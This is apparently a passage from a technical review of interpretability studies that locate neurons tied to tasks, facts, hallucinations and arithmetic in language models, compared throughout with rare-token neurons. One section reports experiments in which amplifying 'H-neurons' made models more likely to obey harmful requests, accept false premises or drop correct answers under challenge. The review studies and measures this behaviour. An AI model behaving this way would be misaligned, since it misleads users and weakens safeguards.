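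This result is relevant to rare-token neurons because GPT-2 is one of the two model families in which Liu and colleagues found them. Apparently, rare-token neurons can develop in models that have no separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning, although the rare-token studies also included larger versions of GPT-2, which might do a little better on these tasks. Nobody seems to have looked for rare-token neurons in the six larger models, so no model is known to have both kinds of specialisation.

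### Mixed results from earlier studies

Before the study of 46 tasks, Song, He and colleagues (2024) located task-specific neurons for eight public tasks by focusing on the tokens that mattered most to each task. In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, they report that the results of inhibiting and amplifying these neurons confirmed their method.

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi et al. (2025) adapted a technique that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They compared a model's activations on sentences with its activations on lists of non-words, and selected the one per cent of units with the most significant differences. Ablating these units disrupted next-word prediction and lowered scores on language tests.

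The same technique gave inconsistent results for reasoning, since ablating the units selected for demanding mental tasks affected mathematics scores in only some models. The first version of *The LLM Language Network* (2024) reports that ablation impaired language in every model tested, but reports specialisation for reasoning in only three and for social inference in only four.

Even the language result may have another explanation. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activation will tend to select these units, and setting them to zero could severely impair a model whatever their role. A comparison with random units doesn't rule this out, because a random set would contain few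 such units.

Hanna and colleagues instead studied circuits in five pre-trained models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose five tasks that test grammar and word meaning, and five that require knowledge or reasoning, such as naming a capital city or tracking which box contains an apple. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when all connections outside it carried activations from a contrasting prompt.

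By overlap, there was hardly any division between the two groups. The median overlap was 0.15 for two language tasks, 0.11 for two knowledge or reasoning tasks, and also 0.11 for one of each. The researchers then ran each circuit on the other tasks and calculated how much of the model's performance it recovered:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

Here $m$ is the intact model's performance, $m_C$ is the circuit's, and $m_\emptyset$ is the model's performance on the contrasting prompt. The median score was 0.11 between two language tasks and 0.14 between two non-language tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 across the groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. By this measure, the language tasks formed a separate cluster, though the similarity within each group was weak, since a circuit for one language task typically recovered only about a ninth of the performance on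 another.

These results differ from what Bayat Makou and colleagues found for token frequency. The circuits they found for rare and common words differed slightly, but connections from one frequency band worked almost as well on the others. Circuits for one task mostly fail on other tasks. This suggests that a model's circuits depend more on the kind of task than on token frequency, although the frequency experiment used only a copying task and the two studies measured performance differently.

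Tasks that seem closely related don't always share much circuitry either. Hanna and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on sums such as "25 + 3 =" and on completing a sentence about a war with a year after the war began. The circuits for the two tasks did not overlap especially strongly, even though both tasks depend on numbers. In the 46-task study, by contrast, formal reasoning tasks overlapped with each other more than tasks in any other domain did. That study used larger models and compared individual MLP neurons rather than connections between whole blocks, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

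### What tasks have in common

There is also good evidence that very different tasks share some components. In the models that Hanna and colleagues studied, every circuit included every MLP block, and they call this shared part an "MLP backbone". It includes the last MLP block, where the rare-token neurons are, but this doesn't show that the same neurons in that block matter for every task. They describe the backbone as the main source of overlap between circuits, but not the only one. When they left it out, each circuit shrank to half its size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

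Related tasks can share smaller units too. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences and selected the one per cent of units whose activations differed most. Several kinds of agreement used the same units, which were entries of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence of a link between two less obviously related abilities, reasoning about other people's beliefs and working out what a speaker means.

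*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* provides the clearest evidence that different tasks share MLP neurons. It covers four tasks: classifying names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. Good neurons help the model with a task, and bad neurons hinder it. The researchers identified 100 good and 100 bad neurons for each task, then looked for neurons that appeared in the sets for more than one task.

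They tried to lower performance by intervening on 100 of these common neurons, silencing good ones and doubling the activation of bad ones. They compared this with the same kind of intervention on each task's own set, which could include common neurons.

| Model | Relative fall in accuracy, common neurons (%) | Relative fall in accuracy, task's own neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.5 | 51.4 |
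| Baichuan 2 7B | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.5 | 33.0 |

In Baichuan 2, interfering with the common neurons damaged performance almost as much as interfering with neurons chosen for each task. Many of the common neurons were in the second half of the network. When the researchers excluded them, the remaining neurons mainly affected the task they had been chosen for.

A neuron can also help with one task and hinder another. In Llama 2 7B, one intervention raised sentiment accuracy by 10.7 per cent but lowered accuracy on commonsense questions by 11.8 per cent. Another raised commonsense accuracy by the same 10.7 per cent but lowered sentiment accuracy by 18.3 per cent. If rare-token neurons behave like this, ablating them could improve one benchmark and harm another, and an average over several benchmarks could hide both effects.

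Still, these four tasks may have looked more alike than they are, because the model answered all of them by choosing one of four letters. A neuron could appear in several sets because it helps with that format. The study shows how easily this can happen. When the researchers amplified neurons that an earlier method had selected for their effect on the correct letter, that letter's probability rose by 139 per cent on average, but the wrong letters' probabilities also rose by 106 per cent. Their own method avoids this by comparing the four letters. When they amplified the good neurons it selected, the correct letter's probability rose by 155 per cent and the wrong letters' fell by 23 per cent. However, this method would still select neurons that help to match an answer to its letter, and the model could use those neurons in any multiple-choice task.

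### Could the test materials create the divisions?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words. Social questions are about people and feelings, and physical questions are about objects and materials, so neurons that respond to those subjects might produce the same four groups without doing any reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by trying to recover the groups from the prompts alone. They scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is the match expected by chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. The best of four measures of prompt similarity scored 0.39, using SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of sentences.

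They also used a regression to test whether belonging to the same domain predicted neuron overlap after accounting for how similar the prompts were. It did with all four measures of similarity, but the coefficient was only 0.14 with SBERT, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the others. So a fair part of the domain effect is associated with similarity in meaning. That may be unavoidable, since problems that need the same reasoning tend to be about the same things.

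These controls cover the prompts but not the answers. Many of the arithmetic tasks have numerals as answers, so a late neuron that promotes "3" over other numbers could score highly in several of them without helping with the calculation. This is a particular concern in the last layer, where neurons act directly on the output tokens. The GPT-2 result is somewhat reassuring, because the same answers produced no clear division among kinds of reasoning in that model. But GPT-2's preferences hardly changed between the two prompts in a pair, so there was less of an effect to find.

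The prompt format could also matter. Seven of the nine physical tasks use a template with two worked examples, and three of the nine social tasks use a similar one. Physical tasks had the highest overlap with other domains, at 4.7 per cent, and some of that overlap might come from the template.

The size of the neuron sets has a large effect on the result:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Ratio |
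|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 1.4 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, as Han and colleagues note. But at 5 per cent, random sets would overlap by only about 2.6 per cent, so chance doesn't explain the 10.2 per cent shared across domains. Ablations in Qwen2.5-32B followed the same pattern. Disturbing the top 5 per cent of neurons lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and by 16.6 points across them. The most important neurons for a task are therefore fairly specialised, but the larger group ranked below them is much less so.

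The way researchers measure importance can also change which neurons seem specialised. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search for neurons specific to English or Chinese in 17 models. Ablating the neurons selected for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in all 17. In 12 of the models, ablating the neurons selected for English did not reliably harm one language more than the other. This asymmetry reversed when the researchers used a different measure of importance. The 46-task study varied the threshold and the type of ablation but used only one measure of importance, so its conclusion that specialised neurons exist is more reliable than its exact figures.

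Most of the evidence also comes from short answers. Han and colleagues calculated importance only at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer, so their scores don't show which neurons matter while the model writes a long solution. They tested ablation on longer text but present only one example, a question about a rubber band left in a hot car. Setting the top 5 per cent of language neurons to zero produced grammatical errors but left the physics correct. Doing the same to the physical reasoning neurons produced errors in the physics but left the grammar intact.

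For rare-token neurons, the biggest limitation is that minimal pairs cancel out whatever the two prompts have in common. A neuron with an activation of 5 on both prompts scores zero, even if the model couldn't answer either prompt without it. Neurons that support every task in this way would be missing from all 46 sets, so the study may underestimate how many neurons the tasks share. The method is also poorly suited to detecting neurons that favour rare or common tokens in general. If "3" and "1" are about equally common, such a neuron would shift their logits by similar amounts, and $m$ would barely change. The method could therefore miss a rare-token neuron that affects an arithmetic answer by raising or lowering the logits of both numbers relative to some other token.

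## Which neurons matter for question answering?

Researchers usually look for question-answering neurons by giving a model questions, recording whether it answers correctly or how much probability it gives the right answer, and scoring the MLP neurons in every layer against that result. The rare-token studies, by contrast, scored the neurons of a single layer against the loss on web text.

Studies that used questions to search for neurons have found small groups that affect or predict answers, mainly in the middle and upper layers. None checked whether these groups include rare-token neurons, and one of the main methods would probably miss such neurons even if they belonged.

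### Knowledge neurons and their critics

An influential early search led to the claim that a handful of neurons store each fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues made it in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), using BERT, a model from Google that fills in missing words. Given a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of ___", they raised a neuron's activation gradually from zero to its actual value $\bar{w}$ and added up the gradient of the right answer's probability $P$:

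$$\text{attribution} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\bar{w})\,d\alpha = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

If nothing else in the layer changes, the score is how much the right answer's probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. It is therefore similar to the loss change in the rare-token studies, but those studies set the neuron to its average activation and measure the effect on web text rather than on a single answer.

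Dai and colleagues traced each fact to two to five neurons, typically in the top layers. Setting these neurons to zero made the right answer less likely and had little effect on other tokens. They tested only fill-in-the-blank sentences and left open whether a model can use the stored facts for reasoning.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They looked for the neurons behind BERT's choice of a singular ("this", "that") or plural ("these", "those") determiner before a noun, and found one neuron for each. The method identified the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". It therefore can't tell a stored fact from a grammatical pattern, though this doesn't rule out neurons that store facts.

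The plural neuron didn't follow the rules of grammar exactly, either. Silencing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but usually appears with plural ones. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons respond to which words tend to occur together.

They also object that the neurons seldom determine the answer. In the agreement tests they highlight, silencing the neurons reversed at most 5.2 per cent of BERT's choices. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7 to 47.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test set.

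ROME, a rival method that rewrites MLP weights, succeeded far more often, but its edits were narrow. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold patterns of word use, which other parts of the model combine into an answer, and that calling these patterns knowledge oversimplifies what the neurons hold.

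### From a free answer to an option letter

In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) kept the attribution score but claimed only to find neurons relevant to a particular question. They applied their method, Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution (QRNCA), mostly to Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons each.

The researchers first turn each free-form question into a multiple-choice one, because the attribution score requires a single output token. In one example, about what the energy given up by electrons is used for, the answer is "produce ATP", and the model only has to write its letter, C. The researchers take the wrong options from other answers in the same subject. They also use three prompt templates and shuffle the options so that the result depends less on any one letter.

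Next, they calculate each neuron's attribution for the correct letter, add the scores over the templates, and divide by the total for all neurons to make questions comparable. The neurons that score at least 20 per cent of the maximum form the question's cluster. Many of these neurons appear in the clusters of unrelated questions too, so the third step reduces their scores:

$$\text{final score} = \text{attribution} \times \log\frac{N}{c+1}$$

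Here $N$ is the number of clusters and $c$ is the number that contain the neuron. With 552 questions, a neuron's attribution is multiplied by 5.6 if it is found in only one cluster and by 0.7 if it is found in half the clusters.

The last step takes the 20 highest-scoring neurons and discards "common neurons", those that appear in more than 30 per cent of clusters. This left an average of 12.9 neurons for questions on six school subjects and 15.2 for factual questions in six languages.

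Chen and colleagues tested these neurons by doubling their activations or setting them to zero. They divided the resulting change in the right answer's probability by the change on unrelated questions, so a ratio of 1 means the neurons affected their own question no more than unrelated ones.

| Neurons | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
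| QRNCA | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |
| QRNCA, common neurons kept | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Adapted knowledge-neuron method | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The share of answers that flipped is easier to interpret than a ratio, which can be very high just because results on the unrelated questions hardly changed. Doubling the neurons flipped 12.6 per cent of answers on school subjects and 16.6 per cent in the language set, and zeroing them flipped 18.2 and 24.8 per cent. Changing random neurons never flipped more than 0.3 per cent. Evidently, changing about a dozen of the 352,256 neurons can change a scored answer.

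However, the researchers selected neurons separately for each question, based on their effect on that question. Rare-token neurons are a single fixed set chosen without reference to any question, so a much smaller effect would not be surprising.

Chen and colleagues tested their neurons on new questions, but without intervening on them. They pooled the neurons for each subject and used only their activity to predict the right option. The predictions were 96 per cent accurate in biology, 67 per cent in chemistry and 89 per cent in geography, almost the same as the full model's.

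Which neurons mattered depended more on a question's language than on its subject. The neurons for any two school subjects overlapped by 35 to 49 per cent, but those for any two languages overlapped by only 2 to 13 per cent. This was despite the questions in every language covering the same five relations, such as birthplace and employer. The result fits Niu and colleagues' view better than the idea that a neuron stores a fact regardless of its wording.

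### What the method discards

Most of the neurons QRNCA kept were in layers 15 to 18 and around layer 30. The common neurons it discarded tended to be in the top layer. Chen and colleagues found that these common neurons promote tokens for option letters such as "B" and "C", punctuation, the names of months, and words such as "in" and "and".

Discarding neurons that affect many answers makes sense in a search for neurons tied to particular facts. But the filter also removes last-layer neurons of this kind, which partly explains why few last-layer neurons appear in the final sets.

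The method also has the same limitation as option-letter scoring, because the model never writes out the answer. The method is meant for long answers, but it finds neurons that help a model recognise the right answer, which may differ from those that help it write one.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that distinguish false answers from true ones. The term is short for hallucination-associated neurons, where a hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. The team asked each model questions from TriviaQA ten times each, with random sampling, and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the words in each response that stated the answer.

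They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output. For neuron $j$ at token $t$, with activation $z_{j,t}$ and output weights $w_j$, the contribution is

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\,w_j \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

where $h_t$ is the output of the whole MLP layer. They averaged this over the answer tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response. From these averages they trained a linear classifier to pick out the answer tokens of false responses. The training penalised non-zero weights, so the classifier ignored nearly all neurons. Those with positive weights are the H-neurons.

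These neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand MLP neurons in six models, with about nine in Llama 3.1 8B and 160 in Mistral 7B. The classifiers were right on 70 to 84 per cent of a balanced set of true and false TriviaQA answers.

Classifiers that used the same number of random neurons were right 56 to 68 per cent of the time, which suggests that many neurons carry some information about whether an answer is true. H-neurons lost their advantage in Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where their classifier scored 43 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for random neurons.

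Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. They could also predict wrong answers, but the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons they selected, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When several neurons carry the same information, a sparse classifier needs only one of them, and small changes in the data can determine which one it uses. When they refitted the classifier on resampled data, the selected sets overlapped by 45 to 69 per cent on average.

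### Do these neurons cause the errors?

Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured what they call over-compliance. Their four tests checked whether a model accepted a false premise, believed a misleading passage, abandoned a correct answer when challenged, or obeyed a harmful request. Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor, by an average of about 3.0 per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by 7 to 9 points. Gao and colleagues describe no control in which they scaled random neurons the same way.

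These tests don't measure accuracy on ordinary questions. Gao and colleagues also based the number of neurons they kept partly on how well the model still did on TriviaQA with those neurons suppressed. They did this to avoid general damage, but it makes the set a poor guide to how much question answering depends on its neurons.

Cavus and colleagues found that silencing nine H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. They consider this a causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce, but silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2 per cent, more than half as large a drop. In MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, silencing the H-neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent, while silencing random neurons raised it to 50.4 per cent, a larger change.

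The significance test compared the model with its H-neurons silenced to the intact model, so it doesn't show that H-neurons matter more than random neurons. The direction of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the idea that these neurons caused wrong answers, since silencing them should then have raised accuracy.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) silenced H-neurons in three models and tested them on 200 new questions from each of six domains. The rate of wrong answers changed by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the activations had no larger effect. They conclude that H-neurons are useful for detecting errors but don't control them, at least in such small numbers. They used greedy decoding, so they could have missed changes in probability that were too small to alter the output.

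### From the base model to the instruction-tuned model

The rare-token studies used models without post-training, so it matters whether neurons keep their roles through post-training. Gao and colleagues tested this for H-neurons by applying the classifiers they had trained on six instruction-tuned models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models.

They reported the results as AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. The classifiers scored above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, for every base model on all three sets of questions, and above 0.86 for the two Mistral models on TriviaQA. The pattern of activity that marks a wrong answer therefore exists, at least in part, before post-training. However, these results were compared only with guessing. Classifiers built on random neurons might also have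 carried over to the base models, since they did better than chance in most tests on the instruction-tuned models.

Comparing weights gave a similar result. Gao and colleagues ranked all neurons by how much post-training had changed their input and output weights, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. H-neurons had an average rank of about 0.97 in Mistral Small, so post-training had changed them less than almost all other neurons. In the Gemma and Llama models, their average ranks were above 0.58, compared with the 0.5 expected for neurons chosen at random.

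This is the most direct evidence that neurons formed by next-token training keep a role in question answering, but it covers only part of what transfer requires. The researchers used questions both to find the neurons and to test the base models. Their results show that a role can last from one stage of training to the next, but not that neurons picked out by their effect on web text, such as rare-token neurons, have a role in answering questions. The evidence from the base models is also limited to prediction, because the scaling experiments used only the instruction-tuned models.

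*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compares entropy neurons in the last layer before and after post-training. It reports that the ratio used to identify them generally changed by less than 1 per cent in the neurons found both times. Rare-token neurons might be just as stable, but no one seems to have checked.

### Answering from memory and answering from a passage

A model can answer a question from memory or from text that the user supplies. Gao and colleagues used TriviaQA without accompanying passages, so it tested memory. When there is a passage, attention heads can copy the answer from it, and the model may not need to retrieve anything it learned in training.

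H-neuron classifiers carry over well between tests of memory. Cavus and colleagues' classifier for trivia had an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions and 0.72 on questions people typed into a search engine. The classifier for search questions scored 0.81 on biomedical ones, although the two had no neurons in common. Different neurons can evidently carry much the same signal, so a lack of overlap doesn't prove that the model handles the two kinds of question differently.

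The classifiers mostly failed when applied to a different kind of task. Vaddi and Vaddi trained one for each of six domains in five models, and the average AUROC fell from 0.78 within a domain to 0.56 across domains. The trivia classifier scored 0.58 on legal cases, 0.62 on financial news and 0.51 on computer code. The prompt supplies the text to be judged in all three. The same classifier scored only 0.60 on school science questions, which come without a passage, so these results are weak evidence that memory and reading rely on different neurons.

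The best transfer was between law and science, at 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both involve structured reasoning. The law and science tests were also the only two of the six that were multiple-choice, so the classifiers may have picked up something about choosing an option. Because subject, format and source of the answer all varied together, the experiment can't separate memory from reading.

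The misleading passages in Gao and colleagues' tests come closer to testing reading alone. A model counted as compliant if it gave the false answer stated in the passage, and amplifying H-neurons made this more common. In an ordinary reading test, a model is marked correct for following the passage. Amplifying the same neurons could therefore raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another.

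A rare-token neuron in the last layer acts after the model has recalled the answer or copied it from the passage, and can only make the resulting token more or less probable. This could affect the answer in both cases, but perhaps not equally. If a rare name appears in the passage, copying may already have made it much more probable than the alternatives, as it often does with repeated text. The neuron could more easily change the answer when the model only weakly recalls the name from memory.

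### Comparing the layers

The three searches looked at every layer, while the rare-token studies looked only at the last.

| Neurons | Model | Where they were found |
|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural neurons (Niu and colleagues) | BERT, 12 layers | Layers 10 and 11 |
| Query-relevant neurons (Chen and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B, 32 layers | Mainly layers 15 to 18 and around 30 |
| H-neurons that recurred across datasets or models (Cavus and colleagues) | Gemma 3 4B, 34 layers | Layers 16, 26 and 29 |
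| Rare-token neurons (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-2 and Pythia | Last layer, the only one searched |

We can't conclude from the table that question answering happens in the middle of the network and rare-token prediction at the end. The rare-token studies would have missed similar neurons in earlier layers, and QRNCA removed many of the last-layer neurons it found. The table also includes only the three H-neurons that Cavus and colleagues singled out, so it leaves out most of the selected neurons.

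The comparison makes it less likely that the question-answering neurons found so far are mostly rare-token neurons. Many of the question-answering neurons are in earlier layers, where nobody has looked for rare-token neurons and where a neuron can also influence later layers and positions.

Gao and colleagues' measure of contribution may also understate the role of last-layer neurons. CETT compares a neuron with the rest of its own layer, so it doesn't show how much the neuron changes the final probabilities. Their formula also appears to record activity while the model is processing an answer token, after it has predicted that token. If the answer is one token long, a last-layer neuron would have affected the prediction one position earlier, where the method doesn't count its activity as part of the answer.

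## Which neurons matter for mathematical reasoning?

Mathematical problems can make very different demands on a language model. The model can complete "226 − 68 =" with a single token, whereas a word problem from GSM8K takes two to eight steps and a competition problem can take hundreds of tokens. A neuron that is vital for single calculations may not help the model choose the next step in a longer solution, so findings from one kind of problem may not apply to another.

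Researchers have found small groups of neurons that models need for single calculations. For longer problems, most of the evidence concerns individual weights or whole layers. None of these studies looked for rare-token neurons. They show that pre-training produces neurons with a role in arithmetic, and that a weak control can easily exaggerate that role.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied single calculations in four pre-trained models. One was Pythia-6.9B, from the same family as some of the models in the rare-token studies. While a model worked on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", they replaced one activation with its value on another calculation, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured the effect on both answers:

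$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

Here $r$ is the right answer (158), $r'$ is the other calculation's answer (38), and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the replacement. A neuron scores highly if replacing its activation makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely. Both fractions are ratios of probabilities, so a high score doesn't always mean a changed answer. If the probability of 38 rose from 0.0001 to 0.001, the first fraction would be 10, but the model would still answer 158.

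In Llama 3 8B, a probe could recover the answer only from the second half of the network. Keeping the 200 highest-scoring neurons in each layer of that half (about 1.5 per cent) and mean-ablating the rest preserved most of the model's performance. The test was run separately for each of the four operations, because about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one narrow rule, such as responding when a number is even or falls within a certain range. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. When the prompt is 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and their combined effect, rather than any single neuron, makes it the most probable answer.

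Setting all the neurons for one rule to zero lowered accuracy on calculations that the rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy fell less on other calculations. The researchers then took individual calculations and removed neurons for several of the rules that applied to each one. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. This is a demanding control because these neurons were also important for arithmetic, yet removing the relevant neurons did much more damage. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined, from step 23,000 to step 143,000.

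The model's mistakes are harder to explain. Slightly more neurons had applicable rules for the calculations Llama 3 8B got wrong than for those it got right, but these neurons raised the logit of the right answer a little less in total. This may be related to the finding that early models did better with numbers that were common in their training data, though Nikankin and colleagues didn't test for that.

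The models had no special training in arithmetic, so next-token prediction alone can produce neurons necessary for a mathematical task. But a ranking based on web text could easily miss them. Web pages seldom require a model to complete a subtraction with a result between 150 and 180, so the neuron in layer 24 would have few chances to affect the loss.

### The same calculation in words and code

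*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether these neurons keep their roles when the format of a calculation changes. The researchers gave three base Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and short word problems. They ranked the neurons in the later layers separately for each format, then selected those that ranked highly in all three.

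Mean-ablating the shared neurons quickly weakened the right answer in every format, whereas ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. The models sometimes solved a calculation in one format but not in another. Llama 3 8B, for example, solved 97 per cent of multiplications written as code but only 75 per cent written as symbols and 65 per cent written as word problems. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from a successful run into a failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

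Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations of the same neurons, not from separate neurons for each format. The results fit this conclusion but don't show where the failures start. In a successful run, these late neurons already carry the answer, so copying their activations supplies it whatever went wrong earlier. The original error might have occurred long before these neurons became active, for example when the model processed one of the numbers.

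Only 31 per cent of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, although the overlap between any two formats was high, averaging 0.75. The word problems each needed only one operation and had a one-token answer, so they don't show which neurons help a model decide what to calculate.

An even smaller group of neurons seems to serve several tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model appears to add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. The researchers identified 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer, that perform the addition for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours.

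To check that the model uses a sum, they copied part of the residual stream from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, and the model usually answered "February". They also copied from month questions that the model had got wrong into plain sums. In 63 per cent of these tests, the model gave the correct total, such as 30 for "twenty months after October", so it had added correctly but converted the total to the wrong month. Neurons can therefore do their part of a calculation correctly even when the final answer is wrong, which a score based only on right answers would not show.

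This sharing fits the comparison of 46 tasks, in which formal reasoning tasks had more neurons in common than tasks in any other domain. Different operations are harder to compare, because the result depends on how researchers select the neurons for each one.

### How many arithmetic neurons are there?

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. When they ran a model on 347 + 231, which is 578, and gave its units neurons the activations from 261 + 512, which is 773, the model could answer 573, with only the last digit changed. In addition tests on Llama 3 8B, replacing activations in this way produced exactly the intended change 51 per cent of the time for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds. The rates were lower in the 70-billion-parameter version, at 15 to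 33.5 per cent.

On average, about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of these groups, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5 per cent per layer in the same model. The difference probably comes from the selection method. Baeumel and colleagues chose neurons whose activations distinguished one pair of digits from another, and many neurons may carry that information without all being necessary.

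They describe the neurons for addition and subtraction as mostly distinct, since the top 100 in each layer overlapped by 9 to 20 per cent, depending on the digit. But a layer of this model has 14,336 neurons, so two random sets of 100 would overlap by only about 0.7 per cent. Most of the top neurons therefore differ, but the two operations share far more of them than chance would predict.

The last layer, where the rare-token neurons are, may contribute more to arithmetic in small models than in large ones. Naganna and colleagues trained probes to read the answer from each layer. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were right more than half the time from layer 19 and were most accurate at layer 29. In the 1-billion-parameter model, which has 16 layers numbered from 0 to 15, they weren't right more than half the time until layer 14 and were most accurate at layer 15, the last. A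 probe can show that a layer contains the answer, but not which neurons put it there. Still, the rare-token studies mostly used small models, where ablating neurons in the last layer might interfere with the calculation itself.

### Reasoning neurons and random controls

To solve a GSM8K problem, a model has to choose each step and keep track of the results as well as do arithmetic. In *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, Rai and Yao (2024) looked for neurons involved in this process in Llama 2 7B. They started with the neurons that were most active while the model worked through examples, then used GPT-4 to select those that promoted words or symbols for seven concepts, such as addition, division and logical connection.

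Rai and Yao identified 113 "reasoning neurons". More than half promoted connecting words such as "then" and "therefore". To test whether the model depended on these neurons, Rai and Yao added random noise to the neurons' output weights and measured the model's accuracy on GSM8K.

| Llama 2 7B | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 16.83 | |
| Noise in the same number of random neurons | 11.37 | 5.46 |
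| Noise in reasoning neurons | 4.54 | 12.29 |

Noise in the reasoning neurons lowered the score by 12.29 points, and noise in random neurons caused a fall 44 per cent as large. Without this control, the whole fall might have been attributed to the reasoning neurons, rather than the difference of 6.83 points.

Even that difference may have little to do with reasoning. A neuron's activation multiplies any noise added to its output weights, so the same noise causes a larger disturbance in a more active neuron. Rai and Yao report an average activation of 2.51 for reasoning neurons and 1.15 for random ones while the model read the prompt. The disturbance from reasoning neurons was therefore about 2.2 times as large, and it did about 2.3 times as much damage. Damage needn't rise in proportion to the disturbance, so the close match could be a coincidence. Still, adding noise to any equally active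 neurons might have done the same harm. A control could test this by using neurons with similar activations that promote unrelated words.

The experiment failed in a newer model, Llama 3 8B. Adding a little noise to only 10 to 20 random neurons reduced accuracy from 45.23 per cent to less than 2 per cent, so almost any group of neurons would have seemed essential. Rai and Yao suggest that the noise pushed the model's activations outside their normal range. Mean ablation is less likely to do this because it replaces an activation with a typical value.

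They also found that active reasoning neurons don't guarantee good reasoning. When the worked examples in the prompt contained nonsense such as "21 − 15 = Dawson", accuracy fell to 7.58 per cent, but the reasoning neurons were still active 1,087 times, compared with 1,119 before.

### Separating mathematics from general language

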